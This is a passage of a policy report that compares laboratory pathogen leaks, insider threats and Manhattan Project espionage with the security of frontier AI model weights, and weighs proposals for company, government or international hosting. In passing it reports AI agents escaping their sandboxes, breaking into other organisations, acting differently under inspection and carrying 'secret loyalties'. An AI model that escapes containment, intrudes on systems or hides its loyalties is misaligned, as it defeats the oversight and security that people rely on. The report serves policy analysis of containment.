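The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) concludes that waste water containing live virus probably leaked from the laboratory site's drains, which had cracked pipes, invading tree roots and unsealed manholes. Heavy rain in July may have made the leak worse. Construction vehicles then probably picked up contaminated mud and drove past the first infected farm. The investigators found no sign that staff had released the virus deliberately.

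Investigators could not establish whose virus it was, because the three organisations used almost identical strains. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* notes that Merial handled much larger quantities than the institute. That makes Merial the more likely source, but the drains connected both organisations, and GAO reports a disagreement over who had to maintain a key pipe. The local authority decided there was too little evidence to prosecute either organisation.

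Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak for the government, found "a creeping degradation of standards" at the site, according to The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (2008). A second leak that November convinced him that the organisations still did not communicate well enough. The government department that licensed the site was also a major customer of the institute, so it had an interest in keeping the work going. The British government later moved regulation of animal pathogens to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such interest.

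A host can also lose containment when equipment it shares with its neighbours fails. In July 2008 a bird flew into a transformer on the CDC's campus in Atlanta and cut the power to several high-containment laboratories. One backup generator failed and disabled the others. The fans that keep pathogens inside by drawing air inwards stopped for about an hour. GAO concluded that staff should test each layer of containment separately, because a laboratory may appear safe when only one of its layers still works.

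Similar accidents could happen when a company installs a model at a government laboratory. Each organisation may secure its own part and assume the other looks after the connection between them. If the weights leak, they may be unable to tell whose copy got out unless they have marked the copies.

### Comparing the cases

| Host | Case | From release to discovery | Who discovered it | From discovery to public disclosure | Known harm |
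|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Texas A&M, 2006 | 66 days | The patient and her doctors | About a year | One serious infection |
| Company | Lanzhou, 2019 | About 4 months | A neighbouring institute | About a week, but a year for the full toll | Over 10,000 infections |
| Civilian agency | CDC anthrax, 2014 | About a week | Its own staff | 6 days | None |
| Military | Dugway, 2015 | About a decade | A company that received a sample | Less than a week | None |
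| Military | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Days | Local doctors | 13 years | At least 66 deaths |
| Institute and companies | Pirbright, 2007 | Probably about 2 weeks | A farmer | Days | Eight farms infected |

Six well-known accidents cannot show which kind of host has the most accidents. The CDC looks best in the table, but its influenza accident would have looked worse, and other agencies may have done better or worse without anyone hearing about it.

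The amount of pathogen a site handled seems to have mattered more than the type of institution. The accidents at Lanzhou and Sverdlovsk did by far the most harm to people, and both sites were plants that made bacteria in bulk. Pirbright probably also counts as bulk production, since Merial grew the virus there in large volumes. The accident at Texas A&M, a research laboratory, infected one person. For AI, the closest equivalent of bulk production is running many copies of a model at once, which companies do far more than universities. A small research group with one copy on a few machines would have fewer chances for an accident, although a thief would need only that copy.

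Outsiders discovered most of the releases. Only the CDC's staff noticed their own institution's mistake first, partly by luck. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had also been breaking into other organisations for some time before their developers found out. A host that wants to learn of its failures early should make it easy for neighbours, customers and victims to report them.

### Reported releases and what they measure

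In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases made anybody ill. Most of the losses resulted from record-keeping errors, such as staff destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

Registered institutions reported 83 of the releases and unregistered ones reported 190, but the published figures do not separate universities, companies and agencies. The unregistered institutions are mostly hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may open a patient's sample without knowing what is in it. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked at unregistered laboratories, so many more people encountered these pathogens unexpectedly than through research known to be dangerous.

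The totals were lower a few years earlier. Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, which reproduces official reports to Congress, gives 193 releases for 2018 and 219 for 2019. In 2018, 138 releases happened because somebody handled the material outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. The rise since then could mean that laboratories have become more careless, doctors are sending them more infected samples, or staff are reporting more of the releases that occur.

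Better reporting explains much of the longer trend. In mid-2007, about 350 institutions had permission to hold select agents, and the CDC had received reports of only 15 exposures since 2006. In 2024, about 230 registered institutions reported about 41 exposures, roughly six times the earlier rate per institution. Reporting probably increased because the Texas A&M fine frightened other institutions into reporting and guidance issued in 2008 clarified what they had to report. Laboratories are unlikely to have become six times as dangerous, especially after years of extra training and inspection.

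A regulator can partly tell careless hosts from honest ones by comparing their minor incidents with their serious ones. A laboratory that reports thirty harmless spills and no infections is probably recording nearly everything. One that reports no spills and then has a serious infection, as Texas A&M did, has probably missed or hidden many smaller incidents. The same comparison would work for AI hosts, so a company that publishes many minor cases of misbehaving agents may well be safer than one that publishes none.

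### Insiders and inspectors

The strongest parallel with AI concerns people who already have access. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sole culprit in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He had died of an overdose a week earlier, so no court tested the accusation. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

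Ivins looked after a flask holding a litre of liquid with 30 billion spores per millilitre. According to GAO, nobody at the laboratory had the job of monitoring how scientists used such material. Anyone could have taken some and topped the flask up with water. Even if somebody had counted the spores, normal counting error could have hidden a loss of 5 per cent, or 1.5 trillion spores. A thief could also have taken a tiny amount and grown more elsewhere.

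Screening did no better. Ivins kept his security clearance while the FBI investigated him, and he passed a polygraph examination about the attacks. When he lost access to the high-containment laboratories in November 2007, he was certified under the Army's personnel reliability programme, which resembles the yearly screening of nuclear workers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, found little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous insiders, which weakens the case for copying them at AI hosts. But if guilty, Ivins would be the only known culprit among several thousand people with similar opportunities over some 60 years, and it is hard to prove that any programme reduces a risk that small.

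Outside inspection helped in several of these cases, but inspectors mostly saw what hosts chose to record. When members of Congress asked why a watchdog group had found the Texas A&M infection before the CDC did, a GAO official replied that inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. The CDC also had too few inspectors. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of laboratories they covered at the second-highest biosafety level (BSL-3) rose from 415 to 1,362, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28, leaving each with about 49 laboratories instead of 17. An AI regulator could fall behind even faster, since a company can add a thousand AI agents in an afternoon.

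The CDC also holds select agents itself, which creates a conflict of interest. The programme reduces the conflict by having the Department of Agriculture lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. A government institute that both tested companies' models and hosted dangerous ones would need a similar arrangement.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Pathogens and model weights can both be reproduced, but weights are easier to copy. Growing anthrax takes equipment, skill and time, and a batch may fail, while a computer can copy a model's weights perfectly in minutes. An outbreak can also end. The *Brucella* from Lanzhou rarely spreads between people, and British officials stopped the 2007 outbreak by killing infected herds and restricting the movement of animals. No such measure would remove a leaked model from every computer that holds it.

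Theft of weights may also leave no evidence that an outsider could find. All six releases in the table eventually left some, such as a sick patient or a growing culture, so the discovery times in the table probably underestimate how long an AI theft would go undetected.

AI hosts have an easier task in one respect, because a computer can record each time a program reads the weights, whereas nobody can count every bacterium in a flask. The Army also could not have built an equivalent of the SL5 draft's limit on the rate of outgoing data, because an invisible speck of anthrax is enough to start a new supply.

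The most important difference between pathogens and AI models is that pathogens do not plan. Engineers can design a filter for particles of a known size, and the bacteria will not search for a gap or behave differently during an inspection. But OpenAI's agents found their own ways out of their sandboxes. Biologists also choose a laboratory's safety level based on what they know about how a pathogen spreads. Developers learn what a new model can do largely by running it, so an AI host has to contain the model before it has that information.

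## Proposals for who should host the most capable models

Companies hold nearly all the most capable AI models because they trained them, not because anyone chose companies as the safest hosts. Some proposals would leave the models with companies under stricter rules, while others would transfer the models to a government or to an institution shared by several parties. Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

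### Companies as hosts under stronger rules

Companies already have the computers, the staff and the models, so stronger rules could improve containment without moving any of them. Without such rules, a company has too little reason to pay for strong security. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit during a war, and the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. A rule that binds every developer would also remove the competitive disadvantage of spending more on security.

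In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a scheme needs a capable lead body, clear requirements, compliance checks and real penalties, and that security gaps are more common where any of these is weak. They then rated four options for AI.

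| Option | Who takes part | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law that a new federal institute enforces | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
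| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, but they make sense because they largely depend on who can opt out. Under the law, no developer of high-risk models could opt out, and regulators could suspend a developer's operations or send government hackers to test its systems. Under the procurement scheme, a company could escape the standard by giving up federal customers. Anthropic remained a leading developer after losing most of its classified Pentagon work in 2026.

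A legal regime lasts only if Congress maintains it. The federal programme that required chemical plants to guard against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and inspectors lost the power to enter the plants. Supporters of regulation can reply that a lapse would only return AI companies to their present position, whereas a government host that Congress neglected would still have the model weights.

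Nevo's plan relies more on public money and expertise. The government would release its anti-tampering technology to chipmakers, pay for tools that rewrite insecure software, and speed up clearances so that key company staff could receive secret warnings. It might also exempt some AI jobs from ordinary employment law to allow closer screening, as it already does for nuclear power. Nevo wants SL5 protection to be ready before anyone has to activate it.

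But Nevo leaves open whether companies would have to adopt these tools, and companies may not do so voluntarily. OpenAI already had software that could have detected its agents' misbehaviour before the Hugging Face intrusion, but did not run it on those tests. Nevo responds that a government with the tools ready can decide later whether to require them.

### Companies with investors around the world

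The philosopher Nick Bostrom would also keep AGI in companies, but with shares on sale to people and governments everywhere, including strategic rivals of the United States. A state that profits from a company has less reason to sabotage it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a bargain in which the host government sets safety rules and can vet technical staff or halt development, and in return promises not to seize the company.

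The incentive is probably weak, because a government could collect dividends and still steal the weights. Bostrom concedes that shares would not currently persuade rival states to abandon their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent.

One of Bostrom's protections for investors also conflicts with containment. To make seizure harder, the company would spread its data centres, and perhaps its weights, across several countries, but each extra copy would give thieves another target. Bostrom therefore limits the spread of data centres to what security allows. He also suggests a remote switch that would stop the US data centres unless enough countries kept sending coded approvals. This would protect investors without giving anyone a copy of the model, although a hacker who blocked the messages could shut the company down.

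### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Companies could merge their work under defence contracts, so the government would not have to employ the researchers directly. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

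Aschenbrenner's argument is partly about theft. In a companion essay on security, he cites an unnamed expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert believed only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but private hosts lack the government's powers to investigate staff and imprison leakers.

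Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US armed forces for centuries. He thinks AI companies' own safeguards have a worse record, probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week.

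*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, objects that most military technologies do not resemble the atomic bomb. A secret project makes sense if rivals cannot easily reproduce some hard step, but the software that helps models reason and use tools is easy to reproduce. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that training is the hard step, since it is very expensive and a thief who copies the weights avoids that expense.

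Staffing is a more practical difficulty, because clearances would exclude many foreign researchers and other engineers might refuse to move to a remote site. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) reports Nevo's reply that most AI research does not require direct access to a frontier model's weights, so only small groups would have to accept the strictest conditions.

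Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes government controls that stop short of a full government project. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. For models that can plan strategically and act on their own, companies would need staff with security clearances and government-audited data centres, and the models and the methods for building them would become state secrets.

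Making private research secret is legally difficult in the United States. Since 1946, the law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, but even there the government has struggled to stop publication. In 1979 it won a temporary order blocking the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Arnold's scheme would be easier to enforce through contracts in which staff agree to secrecy in return for access, but outsiders who discovered the same method could still publish it.

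### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

Proposals for a government project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. For security, scientists at Los Alamos lived with their families behind fences, and Army censors read their letters.

At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos despite its security. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, described the plutonium bomb in detail to a courier in June 1945, weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, recruited from Harvard at 18, separately passed on the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sketched parts of the explosive system. Historians identified the fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Another spy, George Koval, monitored radiation at the project's plants in Oak Ridge and Dayton.

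American security officers caught none of the spies during the war. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after codebreakers had deciphered old Soviet telegrams. By then the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved the Soviet program a year or two.

Fuchs came with a British delegation. British officials had cleared him even though his communist past was in their files, and General Groves, who ran the project, accepted their word. Several of the spies acted out of political conviction, which a search for debts or criminal records would not have revealed.

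The Manhattan Project shows that isolation and military control are not enough to keep a secret, though it does not show that a company would have done better. The spies took drawings and ideas, not a bomb. A government AI project might fail in the same way, by guarding its weights well but losing its algorithmic insights. Losing the weights would be worse than Fuchs's spying, because Soviet engineers still needed four years and enormous factories to build their bomb, whereas a state with stolen weights would need only enough chips to run them.

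The Manhattan Project's secrecy was more effective against American overseers than against Stalin, who knew of the project before Harry Truman did. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and that Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

### Concentrated power and misuse by the host

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Competing developers employ experts who could recognise misconduct at a rival, and they have a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models to the public. A single project would face neither pressure and could more easily hide a "secret loyalty", meaning that a model covertly serves one person or group.

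Aschenbrenner replies that companies could seize power too, and that a government can build in checks. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. Forethought doubts that such checks would last, because a very powerful project could ignore them but could not simply ignore a competitor with an equally good model.

Forethought thinks that centralising development in a single project could make model theft more or less likely. If each of three companies independently had a 10 per cent chance of losing a frontier model to theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). A single project would reduce proliferation if its own chance of theft stayed below 27 per cent. It would have more money and fewer security systems to defend, but foreign states would also attack it harder.

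A secret host's misuse of its own model is harder to deal with than theft, because the people who run the host also decide what outsiders may see. US intelligence agencies answer to inspectors general, two congressional committees and, for some surveillance, a secret court. Until 2015 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The court's judges repeatedly approved the programme, and the committees knew about it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper denied that it did so "wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying why. The public found out through Edward Snowden's leak, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful.

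Large abuses of power have usually needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or leak. AI would weaken this further check, because agents that seldom refuse could do much of the helpers' work, whether at a company or an agency.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to make a centralised US project safer, without taking a position on whether the country should have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to stop new models from being trained or given wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. The project would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

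Urgent warnings would go directly to the most senior leaders, as in CRITIC, a government system for emergency intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A president might ignore the board's votes or dismiss its members, as President Trump dismissed many inspectors general. The board would be harder to ignore if the project's computers could not start a training run without a cryptographic key that only the board held. Copies of the activity logs could also go to a body outside the project, such as Congress's auditors. Neither measure would stop a determined government for long, but it would have to break a rule where others could see it.

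### National laboratories and enclaves inside companies

A public-private host could combine the government's powers with a company's skills. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale SL5 data centres, and private partners would help run them, as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Military and intelligence agencies would handle physical security and counterintelligence. The private partners could offer higher salaries than the civil service and keep their own engineers.

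When the University of California ran Los Alamos, responsibility for security was divided and the penalties for failures were weak. To avoid these problems, a contract for an AI site could give one official authority over both the operator and the guards, and make much more of the operator's fee depend on security.

A classified enclave inside a company would be less disruptive. The weights would stay on the company's premises, in a closed area that the government inspects. Defence manufacturers have worked like this for decades. Bostrom lists the controls they accept, including security clearances, limits on what foreign staff may see, government employees stationed in their plants, and restrictions on what foreign shareholders can learn.

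The danger is that the company will bring its ordinary working habits into the enclave. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Americans with clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the commands for them, but many lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice within days of the report. An AI enclave could avoid that mistake by requiring anyone who supervises another person's work to understand it, but people with that expertise are scarce and mostly busy building models.

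### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has belonged jointly to its member states since 1954. An AI institute set up the same way could split the cost of computers among its members and give smaller countries a say. No single government could easily misuse the institute's models in secret, because staff from other countries would work there too.

CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Bostrom doubts that an AI institute could prevent espionage with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. Expelling a member country would not solve this, because its researchers would remember how the institute's models worked. CERN did not face this problem when it ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, because the roughly 500 scientists affected had no dangerous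 secrets to take home.

Urenco is a closer precedent for sharing dangerous technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, spent just over two weeks at the Dutch plant in 1974 translating secret German designs. A colleague, Frits Veerman, warned his employers about Khan, but they did not act. Khan went home at the end of 1975 with what he had learned, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

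Urenco has since shared the benefits of its technology without sharing the designs. It built a plant in New Mexico with centrifuges that arrived as "black boxes", so that the Americans could enrich uranium without learning how the machines worked. An AI institute could likewise let its members use a model while a small group in one country guarded the weights. But the other members would then have to trust that country, and the institute was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

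A shared institute would also leave other projects running unless its members agreed to stop them. Bostrom points to Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites, which did not prevent the Soviet Union from creating a rival, Intersputnik.

### What academics could add and expose

Academics could take part under any of these hosts. Aschenbrenner thinks universities now contribute very little to progress at the frontier, so their main value would be as critics. They could repeat a host's safety tests and look for faults its staff have reasons to overlook.

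Outside researchers could work on the host's computers without receiving the model's weights. The US Census Bureau similarly lets outside researchers study confidential records in secure rooms, many of them on university campuses. Those researchers must pass a background check and swear lifelong secrecy, and officials review their results before release.

The review would be harder for AI because officials can check a statistical table for personal data fairly mechanically, but they might not notice that a paper about a model's inner workings gives away a training method. According to Tschirhart and Stockton, researchers have also used repeated questions to reveal part of one of OpenAI's models. Doctoral students would take what they had learned to their next employer. A host could also use the review to suppress embarrassing findings, so researchers should be able to appeal to somebody outside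 the host institution.

### US policy in 2026

The United States has not adopted any of these proposals, but in 2026 the government gained much more influence over who can use frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, required officials to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered", and their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government choose together. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

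The order rules out using this voluntary arrangement to create a licensing requirement. It calls for protection against insiders while the government has access, but does not specify whether officials would receive the weights or only use the model on the company's computers. If they received the weights, each test would create another copy that could be stolen.

Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, though Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's weaker models stayed available. On June 26 the government allowed some US companies to use Mythos again, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later, after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export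 restrictions* (2026).

Under pressure from the administration but without a formal order, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default.

For those weeks in June, the companies kept the weights while the government largely decided who could use the models. The government took on a substantial part of a host's job without any responsibility for guarding the weights. The later framework for early access is hard to judge because it remains secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials completed it in early August, and calls it "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know which models it covers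 or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose some of its access.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent directors oversee the whole process. They should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems.

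The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation, the weakest option in the RAND table, though it leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although their data centres ran other companies' models. The controls that Mascellino lists mostly concern what models do, so a company that followed all of them might still protect its weights poorly.

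### Transition risk

Any change of host creates opportunities for theft during the move. Staff copy the weights to the new site before they delete the old copy, and guards at the new site do not yet know who belongs there. People who dislike the change leave with what they know. Two sergeants who left Los Alamos in 1946, as the Army was preparing to hand over the atomic programme, took secret papers home as souvenirs, and the FBI recovered them only the following year.

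| Proposal | What has to change | Main new opening |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standards for companies | Equipment and procedures | Mistakes while engineers rebuild systems in use |
| Enclave inside a company | Some staff and weights move within the company | Excluded staff leave, or work around the barrier |
| Government-owned laboratory | Weights and staff move to a new site | Two copies, and confusion over who guards what |
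| Central US project | Several companies' weights, staff and insights come together | A spy from any one company can reach the others' secrets |
| Multinational institute | Weights and staff cross borders | A spy needs to pass only the weakest country's vetting |

A central project would be especially risky if Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The project would need those companies' staff, so it would probably hire some of the spies. Clearance checks would catch a few of them at best, and a government in a hurry would let people start before their checks were complete.

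Forethought warns that a single project might provoke foreign states to attack before its defences were ready. Aschenbrenner sees the same danger as a reason for the government to start early, because imposing extreme security all at once would slow research far more than adding it gradually. The two points are compatible, since a government could build the site, vet the staff and have its own hackers attack the empty system before any model arrived.

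An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best weights each year. Moving to a new host would raise that chance to 20 per cent during the year of the move, then lower it to 2 per cent a year.

| Chance of no theft after | Stay with the company | Move to the new host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 80% |
| 2 years | 81% | 78% |
| 3 years | 73% | 77% |

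The move yields a net benefit only in the third year. By then, the models the host moved would be badly out of date, so most of the benefit would apply to models that did not exist when the move began. A new host should therefore leave existing models where they are, if it can, and start with a model that its staff train at the new site.

A model's importance may become clear only after training. Nevo suggests that pilot sites could take in such a model, but this would mean moving the weights just when foreign states most wanted them. The company would have to protect the model until the move was complete, so stronger security there would be useful even to people who expect the government to take over.
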